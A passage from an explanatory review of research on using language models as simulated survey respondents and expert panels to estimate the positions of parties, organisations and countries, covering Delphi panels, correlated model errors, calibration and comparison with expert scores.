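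The most promising results for individuals come from more detailed personas. Park and colleagues (2024) simulated over 1,000 Americans using two-hour interviews with each of them. The simulations reproduced people's answers 82 to 86 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If a person repeats 80 percent of their answers and the simulation matches 68 percent, it scores 85 percent. The interviews also made accuracy more equal across racial and ideological groups.

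Giving a model more information about a person does not always make the simulation more accurate. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Brucks and colleagues ran 19 studies with simulated versions of real people, each based on that person's answers to more than 500 questions. Suchecki and Florès report that the simulations correlated with their human counterparts at only about 0.2. The simulations' accuracy was 74.8 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for personas given only demographic facts. Interviews may work better because people explain their reasons, but an analyst who can interview farmers for two hours can also ask them directly about the bill.

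Researchers can also train a model further on real survey answers. Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with two global surveys, and Wang reports that the model's distribution of answers came closer to the human one. The gain was smaller on questions that were not in the training data, which would normally include an analyst's question about a new bill.

### What carries over to named organisations

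A ministry or an association normally has one official position on a bill, so a model has no distribution of answers to narrow. Its training data may also include a lot about a well-known organisation but probably nothing about a particular farmer. The near-zero correlations for individuals are therefore compatible with the correlations of around 0.9 that researchers have found for named parties.

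The tendency to answer from a label probably carries over to stakeholder groups. A model with little information about a regional farmers' union may give it the position of a typical farmers' union, much as Qwen gave everyone in a country the same views. It may also place business groups and environmental groups further apart than they are. An analyst can test for reliance on the label by replacing the union's name with a general description. If the score stays the same, the model may have no specific information about the union, or the union may be typical.

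A model could mistake the direction of a scale just as easily when scoring organisations, so the prompt should always describe both ends in words. Accuracy also varies among organisations, mainly because recall-based scores are weaker for little-known actors. Random errors are a bigger problem than in a silicon sample, where averaging hundreds of answers partly cancels them, because an error in a single ministry's score stays in the forecast.

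The loss of variation matters again when an organisation's position depends on its members, for instance when a union must hold a vote before signing an agreement. The analyst then needs to know how the members are divided, and silicon samples are particularly bad at estimating this. Earlier membership votes, or a conversation with a few regional officers, would be a better guide.

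## Simulating a panel of experts

Experts who discuss an estimate in person may defer to the most senior or confident person. The Delphi method, which researchers at the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange arguments without knowing who made them. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stabilize.

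In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note that three Delphi rounds typically take three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They tried replacing everyone involved, including the facilitator, with language models.

### A Delphi panel made of models

Lorenz and Fritz mainly wanted to estimate cyber risks, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. They had one model play a panel by prompting it with five personas: a network defense specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. A model also acted as mediator and wrote the anonymous summary between rounds.

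Nobody can observe most of these risks directly, so Lorenz and Fritz began with numbers they could check, the success rates of AI systems on three public tests of hacking ability. They removed one system's result, showed the panel the other systems' results, and asked for the missing number. The personas answered only once, without feedback, so this part of the study does not show whether the Delphi rounds help.

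With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panel's average estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The personas' ranges of plausible values were much less reliable, and contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the exercise without the names and descriptions of the systems and tests, leaving only the numbers. The average correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on a test called Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another, CyberGym. These negative values are less bad than they look, because someone who knows only the other systems' results will guess near their average. That average is slightly lower when the missing result is a high one, so the guesses tend to correlate negatively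 with the true results.

Nearly all of the accuracy thus depended on the models being able to identify each system, but they had probably not memorized the results. When they had to recall the Cybench results without seeing any other results, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points and Claude by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 for the panels. The panels were also almost as accurate on systems whose results came out after the training cutoff. More likely, the models had learned roughly how capable each system was and could place it among its rivals. The briefing may also have helped, since its description of Claude 4 Opus mentions a "higher success rate".

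A panel would find it similarly easy to place one trade association among nineteen others whose positions were known, but analysts rarely know that many positions at the start.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds and the mediator to reproduce three studies of human experts. In one of them, Murray and colleagues (2025) had asked two panels how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI models of varying ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, and Claude's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so agreement with one of them is only weak evidence of accuracy.

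Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked experts about ten quantities relevant to ransomware. The simulated panels came close to the human experts on probabilities but not always on counts. For the number of attackers with access to the most capable AI, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175. In the third study (Bamber and colleagues, 2019), experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. Reproducing all three studies cost about $180.

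One disagreement with Barrett's experts arose because the question could be read two ways. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay, so they started from $550,000. On each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, the average across all victims.

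Claude's fifth persona first estimated $575,000. After reading in the mediator's summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, it cut its own to $275,000. The feedback had moved the only persona that read the question as intended toward the majority's mistake. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate was within 6 percent of $550,000.

The word "position" could cause the same problem. Some personas might score what a forest owners' association demands in its letter, and others what its negotiators would accept. The average would measure neither, so an analyst should read the personas' written reasons before averaging their scores.

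### Why many personas are not many experts

Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much the personas diversified the panel. On Barrett's questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. On Murray's questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude.

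Adding more personas doesn't seem to help. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of specialists and had it answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The simulated panel's median forecasts were about as accurate as the human panel's, but so were forecasts that GPT-4o made without a persona. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation of forecasts in a typical round was 0.03 percentage points among the personas and 0.16 among the human forecasters. At least half the personas typically gave the same number.

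The evidence on whether personas improve accuracy is mixed. Iadisernia and Camassa cite an American study by Hansen and colleagues, who modelled personas on real forecasters and found that forecasts were less accurate without them. A persona may sometimes improve an estimate, but that does not make the estimate an independent opinion.

A formula from survey statistics shows why this matters. Suppose n judges are equally noisy, each with errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two of them correlate at r. The variance of their average is

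Var(average) = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) r)

If the errors were independent, r would be 0, and the average of m judges would have variance σ² / m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

If the correlation r were 0.8, for illustration, twelve judges would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. At r = 0.2, they would be worth 3.75. If each judge is typically off by 10 points, the average of twelve would typically be off by 9.0 points at r = 0.8 and 5.2 points at r = 0.2, compared with 2.9 points if the judges were independent. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number of judges can never exceed 1/r.

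The formula covers only errors that vary from actor to actor. If every judge places every actor ten points too far to the left, that offset does not affect r, and enlarging the panel does not remove it from the average.

### How similar the errors are

Researchers have measured r for language models, though mostly on questions with a few fixed answers rather than on political scales. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had GPT-5.5 play a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, who each judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The errors of the advocate and the domain expert correlated at 0.86, and those of the other two pairs at 0.52 and 0.65.

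Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts it. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. The highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

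Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation (r) of 0.56, compared with only 0.21 for a panel of five small downloadable models that each answered under two different prompts. The table compares these panels. Its last column gives 1/r, the maximum number of independent judges that a panel of similar judges could match, however large the panel.

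| Study | Panel | Judges | Average r | Effective number | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji | Personas of GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli | Models from seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

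A panel can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. On one set of 400 comparisons, the majority answer of the three leading models was right 93 percent of the time, while that of the ten small models was right only 60 percent of the time. The mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5 percent. Small models make different mistakes from large ones partly because they make many more mistakes overall.

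Human judges share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels for each item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. That comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

The scores of US agencies that Wu collected from Llama, Mistral and Phi-4 allow a rough calculation for a political question. If two models a and b correlate with each other at r_ab, and with the 2014 survey of officials at r_as and r_bs, the correlation between the parts of their scores that the survey does not explain is

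(r_ab − r_as × r_bs) / √((1 − r_as²)(1 − r_bs²))

With Wu's correlations, the formula gives 0.53 to 0.77 for any pair of models, so the three models would be equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.5 independent judges. This probably exaggerates the overlap, because a mistake in the survey looks like an error that all three models share. Still, it suggests that the models are no more independent of one another on political questions than on the other tasks.

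### Whether discussion helps

Delphi's feedback rounds are supposed to improve the estimates, and they sometimes do when the panel is made up of different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved by about 4 percent when different models discussed them, but did not improve when three copies of the same model did.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same pattern with small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Groups of three estimated the number of discs in a jar from a photograph, then chatted until they agreed on a number. The agreed numbers had an average squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of each group's first guesses. Groups of copies of one model did not benefit from the discussion.

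The groups also rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and discussion brought their ratings closer to the human reviewers' decisions. This is closer to checking a party's score against an expert survey, since both benchmarks are human judgments. But the models talked freely, while members of a Delphi panel see only a summary. In the jar experiment, models improved less when they saw only one another's numbers than when they talked, so a mediator should probably pass on the arguments as well as the average.

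Copies of one model may gain so little because no copy adds information that the others lack. In Ji's panel, the arguments in the second round were mostly similar to those in the first.

Discussion can also make a panel look more certain than it should. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member the first answer of a real participant. In the two most comparable analyses, the simulated groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement did not indicate accuracy. An analyst should therefore keep the answers given before any feedback. Lorenz and Fritz recommend those answers and the differences between models as a better guide to uncertainty than the spread in the final round.

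### Ranges that are too narrow

The overconfidence of Lorenz and Fritz's personas is typical of language models. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of a country's women with high blood pressure. The models also had to give ranges that would contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Their ranges contained it between 9 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently help.

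Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set the width of its ranges. For some questions with known answers, they divided each error by the width of the model's range. They then chose a multiplier at least as large as about 95 percent of these ratios. Each new range extends above and below the estimate by the original width times this multiplier. In most cases, the new ranges contained the truth about as often as they should.

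The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues say this makes the ranges two to five times wider, but their formula extends the range by the multiplied width on each side of the estimate, so the ranges become four to ten times as wide. Suppose a model places a ministry at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a range of 35 to 45. A multiplier of 2 widens the range to 20 to 60, and a multiplier of 5 makes it cover nearly the whole scale.

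The method also requires known answers on the same subject. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model, and their formula requires 19 for a 95 percent guarantee. An analyst with twenty actors would have to know the positions of nineteen to get a range with that guarantee for the twentieth, unless comparable actors from earlier bills could substitute for them.

### Giving some models more weight

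Organisers of human panels sometimes give more weight to members who have proved reliable. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer seed questions whose answers the organiser already knows. Those who assign high probabilities to the right answers get more weight, and confident mistakes reduce an expert's weight the most.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts this weighting method to language models answering exam questions. On the harder of two exams, weighting raised the accuracy of a mixed panel of seven models from 83.8 to 87.8 percent. The best single model scored 88.0 percent, so the weights mainly reduced the errors introduced by weaker models. A panel of three strong models gained about half as much.

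Weighting can't remove an error that all the models make. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by their accuracy, the panel's accuracy on the main task rose from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. It may therefore be better to look for a model whose errors differ from the others', even if it is not the most accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions about real events. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out hurt the best combination most, because its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so the exact benefit is uncertain.

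Past performance can also be misleading. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions. Weights learned from older questions beat both simple averages and every individual model on newer ones. But the lead of the large commercial models over small ones shrank from 35.8 percent to 8.9 percent on questions that closed after every model's training cutoff. A model can thus receive extra weight partly because its training data contained the answers.

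This problem is hard to avoid for political positions because the obvious source of seed questions is published expert surveys, whose scores the models may have seen. Even if they had not, weights based on those scores would favor the models that best imitate the experts, including any mistakes the experts share. Averaging models with opposite leanings doesn't require seed questions, but the analyst still needs some benchmark to know which way each model leans.

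### Using simulated experts without an answer key

Some risk researchers now consider simulated experts a serious option. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how to estimate the dangers of advanced AI. They listed simulated experts alongside human specialists and professional forecasters, mainly because few people know both AI and the field it might threaten. Jackson and colleagues want simulated experts to follow a structured process such as Delphi. They also call for rigorous validation and for ways to combine the models' estimates with human oversight.

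They also raise two objections. The first is circularity, since AI systems would be helping to judge the risks of AI systems. In political work, this matters mostly when a bill regulates AI and a model has to score the company that made it. The second is that policymakers may not accept even accurate estimates from models. This applies fully to estimates of positions, because an association that dislikes its score will find it easier to dismiss five simulated specialists than five real ones.

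Validation is the hardest of these conditions to meet. An analyst can't look up a ministry's true position the way Lorenz and Fritz could look up how often each AI system had succeeded. Without known answers, the analyst can't measure how far the models' errors overlap, widen their ranges by the right amount or know which model to weight more. Later votes can reveal some positions, but usually too late for the forecast. Otherwise the analyst needs new scores from human experts for at least some of the actors.

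Until such scores are available, asking four or five models from different companies the same plain question makes more sense than inventing dozens of personas for one model. If the models place a ministry at 20, 45 and 70, the analyst knows its position needs more research. If they all place it at 45, they may still share a mistake. The analyst can then remove a document from the briefing and ask again, which takes little effort and shows whether the 45 depends on that document. Analysts can rarely rerun a human Delphi panel this way, and being able to do so may be the most useful advantage of a simulated one.

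## Comparing model scores with those of human experts

Many studies judge a model mainly by how well its scores correlate with the experts'. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, which can happen even when the scores differ. Suppose experts and a model score four actors on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Actor | Experts | Model | Difference |
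|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Environment ministry | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Finance ministry | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Industry association | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the model's scores differ from the experts' by 1 point on average. The two extremes, the environmental group and the industry association, are 3 points apart in the model's scores and 6 points apart in the experts'.

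### What to report besides the correlation

The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences, shows what the correlation leaves out. It is the sum of three parts:

mean squared error = offset² + (s_M − s_E)² + 2 s_M s_E (1 − r)

Here s_M and s_E are the standard deviations of the model's and the experts' scores, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In the example, the model's scores average 5.5 and the experts' average 5, so the offset is 0.5 and contributes 0.25 to the error. The difference in spread contributes 1.25, and the last part is zero because r is 1. The total error of 1.5 therefore comes from the offset and the difference in spread, which the correlation doesn't measure.

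A comparison should report the offset (the mean signed difference between model and expert scores), the mean absolute error, the rank correlation and the ratio of the model's spread to the experts'. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the offset, so the absolute error is also needed. A spread ratio below 1 means that the model places actors closer together than the experts do, as Caliskan and colleagues found with party manifestos. An analyst who needs only the order of the actors can use the rank correlation alone.

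Corti and Siraj report all of these for their scores of 25 parties' environmental positions. The spread ratios were 1.01 for environmental protection and 1.15 for climate change, so the models did not compress the range of party positions. Most of the error came from placing parties too far toward the green end. Although the correlations were above 0.8, only 57 percent of the parties' scores on environmental protection and 39 percent on climate change fell within one standard deviation of the experts' mean, which is roughly where an ordinary individual expert's score would be.

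In Attia and Chudziak's study of Japanese and Korean parties, the models showed the opposite pattern, ranking the parties well but getting the levels wrong. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2 percent of the time, while the true rate was 33.7 percent. Yet when the researchers ranked the parties by these inflated ratings, they found the right top party in 52.8 percent of the cases that named a single top party. Asking the models directly which party was top gave the right answer in 60.0 percent of the same cases, which is not a significant difference.

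Researchers should also break down all of these figures by type of actor. If a model places ten business associations 10 points too high and ten campaign groups 10 points too low, its overall offset is zero. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports accuracy that varied across Swiss parties. The researchers used language models to simulate lawmakers, then compared the simulated lawmakers' ratings of proposals with ratings based on the real lawmakers' speeches about the same proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens and 0.43 for the Liberals, but only 0.25 for the centrist Die Mitte and 0.22 for the right-wing SVP. One explanation given in the study is that conservatives' views are more varied, which gives the model mixed evidence.

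Some apparent disagreement comes from the software that extracts a score from the model's answer. In one check, Attia and Chudziak put the correct answers in the prompt. A program that looked for the verdict in the model's prose recovered the right answer 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent when the model had to end with a labelled line. Before attributing a wrong score to the model, researchers should read a sample of its full answers.

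### How high the correlation could go

A panel's mean is uncertain, so even a perfect measure of parties' positions would correlate with it at less than 1. To estimate a realistic maximum, Benoit and colleagues took the survey with the most respondents in their series, randomly split each country's experts in half, and correlated the halves' means. They repeated this 1,000 times. The average correlation was about 0.90 on most issues, which they treat as the upper bound for a model's correlation with the panel.

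That bound is too low, because half a panel gives a noisier mean than a whole one. Suppose the real differences between parties have a variance of 9, and the random error in a half panel's mean has a variance of 1. Two half panels then correlate at 9/10, or 0.90. A full panel has twice as many experts, so its error variance is 0.5, and two full panels correlate at 9/9.5, or about 0.95. This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists developed to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is made longer. For doubling, it is

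R = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves and R the correlation between two full panels. A model's scores could in principle contain no error at all. An error-free measure would correlate with a full panel at the square root of R, which is about 0.97 here.

The table applies the formula to each issue. The last column roughly estimates how many experts would have to be averaged to match the models' correlation with the full panel. The estimate assumes sixteen experts per party, the median in the survey that Benoit and colleagues split.

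| Issue | Two half panels | Two full panels | Error-free measure and full panel | Models and experts | Experts needed to match the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes versus spending | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Social questions | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 6 |
| Immigration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 6 |
| European Union | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Environment | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 4 |
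| Decentralization | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 |

On social questions and immigration, the models slightly exceeded the supposed upper bound. But on every issue, a second full panel would probably agree with the first more closely than the models did. On taxes and spending, dividing the models' correlation by its corrected ceiling gives 0.90, and squaring this gives 0.81. So even after allowing for noise in the panel, the models' scores do not account for about a fifth of the variation that experts see between parties on this issue. Some of that gap arises because the models were given only manifestos.

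These estimates are approximate. The models' benchmark combined several surveys, most with fewer experts per party than the survey that Benoit and colleagues split in half. With twelve experts per panel instead of sixteen, a correlation of 0.90 between halves would imply a correlation of 0.93 between two full panels and 0.96 between one panel and an error-free measure. Correlations also depend on how widely the parties' positions are spread, and the two sets of parties differ.

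The larger problem is that the formula assumes the experts' errors are independent. If the experts share a mistaken belief about a party, both halves contain the mistake, and the formula counts it as accurate information. Suppose such mistakes account for a tenth of the variation the halves share. A perfect measure of the parties' positions would then correlate with the panel at 0.92, while a model that had learned both the positions and the mistakes could reach 0.97.

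People do share mistakes of this kind. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), five models and three trained people applied the same list of 72 codes to a set of texts, and an expert judged the results without knowing which person or model had produced them. The people sometimes agreed on a reading that the expert rejected in favour of a model's.

A model could be more accurate than the expert panel, but a correlation with the panel can't show that. Benoit and colleagues headed a March 2026 summary of their article with the claim that language models can locate positions in texts "Better Than Experts". Their evidence that models outperform people comes from the coalition agreements, where they compared the models' results with hand-coded texts. Their comparison with expert surveys could show at most that a model does as well as the experts.

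### What a guess from the party family would score

Someone who knows only whether each party is socialist, Christian democratic or far right can also achieve a high correlation by giving every party the average score of its family. The next table shows invented scores for six parties in three families. In the third column, every party has its family's average score. In the fourth, the parties are in the wrong order within every family.

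| Party | Experts | Family average | Order reversed within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Left B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Centre A | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Centre B | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Right A | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Right B | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The family averages correlate with the experts' scores at 0.93, although they give every party in a family the same score. Even the scores reversed within each family correlate at 0.71. Both correlations are high because they pool all the parties, and most of the variation is between families.

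If each party's position is guessed to be the true average for its party family, the correlation with the expert scores is the square root of the share of variation in those scores that lies between families. If that share were three-quarters, the correlation would be 0.87, the same as Benoit and colleagues' models achieved on taxes and spending. Those models may have done more than recognise party families, but without this baseline nobody can say how much more.

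No published study of party positions scored by models seems to report this family-average baseline, though it would take little work to add. Researchers could take the family averages from an earlier survey or from other countries, so that a party's own score does not help to predict it. They could also subtract each family's average from both the model's and the experts' scores and correlate what remains. Accounting for group differences can change the result a great deal, as Wu and colleagues' much lower correlations within each US party showed.

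For a single bill, the baseline would predict each organisation's position from its type. Most people could guess that a steel association opposes a carbon tax and an environmental group supports it. The analyst needs the model to find exceptions, such as a steel company that would accept the tax in return for tariffs on imports, but finding them barely changes a pooled correlation.

Attia and Chudziak did use simple baselines, and their results show why a percentage means little without one. Their models correctly named the party that emphasized an issue most in 58.1 percent of cases, well above the rate for the best fixed guess. The models also rated a party's emphasis correctly to within one level in 58.8 percent of cases, but always giving the same well-chosen level would have achieved this 80.7 percent of the time.

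### Optimistic and pessimistic models

Ratings of democracy provide the clearest evidence that models can rank countries well and still score them consistently too high or too low. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answer the questions that V-Dem puts to its experts. Each model answered 9,063 questions, covering 53 indicators for 171 countries in 2023. One question is about media bias against the opposition, with answers from 0 (the media cover only the official party or candidates) to 4 (they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially).

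The models received V-Dem's exact wording and the name of a country, but no documents. V-Dem published its scores for 2023 after both models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized them. GPT-4o declined to answer 5 questions, and Llama declined 129. The whole exercise cost less than €150, compared with probably tens of thousands of euros for human experts.

For each country, Weidmann and colleagues correlated the model's 53 scores with V-Dem's. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama, with highs of 0.88 and 0.81. These are lower than the correlations for parties, but the test is stricter in one respect. The model has to distinguish a country's stronger institutions from its weaker ones, so scoring Norway as more democratic than North Korea doesn't help.

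The offsets between the models' scores and the experts' were more worrying. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than the experts on average, and it was too low for about 80 percent of them. Llama scored them 0.5 points higher on average, an eighth of the scale's range, and was too high for 97 percent. A researcher who used only GPT-4o would therefore find the world less democratic than V-Dem does, and one who used only Llama would find it more democratic.

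Weidmann and colleagues call these gaps differences, not errors, because nobody knows the true scores. Some critics consider V-Dem's experts too pessimistic. If the critics were right, some of the optimism in Llama's scores would make them more accurate, and GPT-4o's scores would be less accurate than they appear. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which scored twelve countries with four models for about $15, similarly treats agreement with V-Dem as a sign of consensus, not accuracy.

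Both models matched the experts almost perfectly for countries on which the experts agreed with one another. Where the experts disagreed most, GPT-4o's scores were much too low and Llama's were much too high. The limits of the scale may explain part of this pattern. Experts probably agree most about very free and very repressive countries, and even a model that tends to score too high can't score a country above the top of the scale.

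The same link between human and model disagreement appears in work on labelling texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts that different models labelled alike, but only 60 percent on those they labelled differently. Expert judgement is therefore least certain as a benchmark in the hard cases, where an analyst most needs help.

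Weidmann and colleagues also looked at El Salvador and Niger in detail, comparing indicators that are easy to observe, such as whether parties are banned, with harder ones, such as whether wealth determines political power. Llama's scores for El Salvador were far off even on the easy indicators, and GPT-4o's scores for Niger were too pessimistic on both kinds. The models may have answered every question from a general impression of the country, though two countries are not enough to establish this.

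When the researchers averaged the two models' scores, the remaining offset was only about 0.1, and it was the same for easy and hard countries. The overall figure is the average of the two models' offsets, −0.28 and 0.5, which is 0.11. Averaging reduced the offset because one model's scores happened to be too pessimistic and the other's too optimistic. If both had been too optimistic, most of the offset would have remained, and nobody could have known beforehand which way each model's scores would lean. Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a balanced pair requires measuring the models' offsets first, which takes human scores.

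Newer models are not clearly better at this task. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated it in 2026, the average correlation was 0.68 for JEV, 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.59 for Qwen3.8-27B. They reported 0.63 for GPT-4o on the same measure. The newer models may have had an advantage, because V-Dem's 2023 scores were public before developers trained these models. All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, so their scores may partly reflect what a country used to be like.

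### The models' own political answers

Weidmann and colleagues call the offsets "attitudes", but they did not ask the models about their own political views. Many other researchers have, usually with questionnaires written for voters. They generally find that models' answers are somewhat left of centre.

One explanation is that models take on the outlook of the people who make them. In 2024, Buyl and colleagues asked models, in English and Chinese, to describe prominent people from recent history, and examined how favourable the descriptions were. Their paper, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found differences between Western and Chinese models, and between the same model's answers in the two languages. Chinese models tended to favour centralized government, while Western models tended to favour liberal-democratic values.

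Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found no such divide on Swiss policy. He gave 66 models from five countries a German-language questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss parliament had also completed, and compared the answers to 67 questions on issues such as a national minimum wage. All 66 models were to the left of the average member. The two results may be compatible, because a Swiss minimum wage has little to do with the subjects on which Chinese and Western developers differ.

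Because the models agree with one another, later training is a more likely explanation than the text they first learn from. Barmettler cites research by Faulborn and colleagues (2025) in which models started near the centre and moved left when their developers trained them to follow instructions. But the direction can vary by issue. In another study he cites, models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order.

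Question format mattered even more in Barmettler's second test. He gave nine leading models short official summaries of 48 proposals that the Swiss had voted on, and told them to vote yes or no. Eight answered often enough to analyse. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the proposals. How far left a model stood on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

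Two of the models rejected most of the 48 proposals: Grok rejected 45 and Mistral 40. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so a study that used proposals from only one side would have made them appear to favor the other.

Language affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 percent of the proposals, while Mistral did so on 50 percent. Llama voted yes on 65 percent of proposals in German but 94 percent in Italian. Mistral's yes votes rose from 17 percent in German to 82 percent in Romansh, though it also refused to answer 42 percent of the time there.

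*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) questions whether this research can establish bias, because political neutrality has no agreed definition. A model that agrees equally with every party in Switzerland might look far left in the United States. An error in placing an actor is easier to define, since researchers can at least compare the model's score with the experts' scores.

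### Whether a model's politics affect its scores

Most studies of political leanings measure a model's own views, but an analyst estimating actors' positions on a bill needs to know how accurately the model places those actors. A model whose answers favor higher taxes could still correctly place a party that wants to cut them. It could also misjudge every trade association even if it gives neutral answers about its own views.

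A few studies come closer. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes one by Hernandes and Corsi, in which GPT-4 classified news sources as slightly further left than people did. It also cites work in which models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Yang and Menczer, who found only moderate agreement between models and experts on information sources. The models' errors followed political lines, and giving a model a political role could make them worse.

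These results suggest a link, but they don't show whether a political leaning would move an actor's score left or right. De la Cerda and colleagues found that right-leaning human experts place parties slightly further left, perhaps because the parties look left-wing relative to the experts' own views. If models worked the same way, a left-leaning model would place other actors too far right. GPT-4's classifications of news sources seem to have gone in the opposite direction.

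The offset on environmental issues is equally hard to interpret. Models that lean green might rate parties as greener than they are, but a neutral model would do the same if the manifestos exaggerated the parties' green intentions. On climate change, the offsets of Corti and Siraj's three models ranged from 0.51 to 1.12 points. Nobody can say whether the greenest model had the largest offset without the models' own answers on climate policy.

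The language of the text and the names in it can also affect scores. When Benoit and colleagues translated manifestos before summarizing them, agreement with the experts tended to fall, so translation does not necessarily solve a model's weakness in a language. Their test of party names was reassuring, as GPT-4o's scores with and without the names had a correlation of 0.99. But the correlation would still have been 1 if the names had made the model score left-wing parties further left and right-wing parties further right by a constant proportion. Comparing the spread of the two sets of scores would reveal this.

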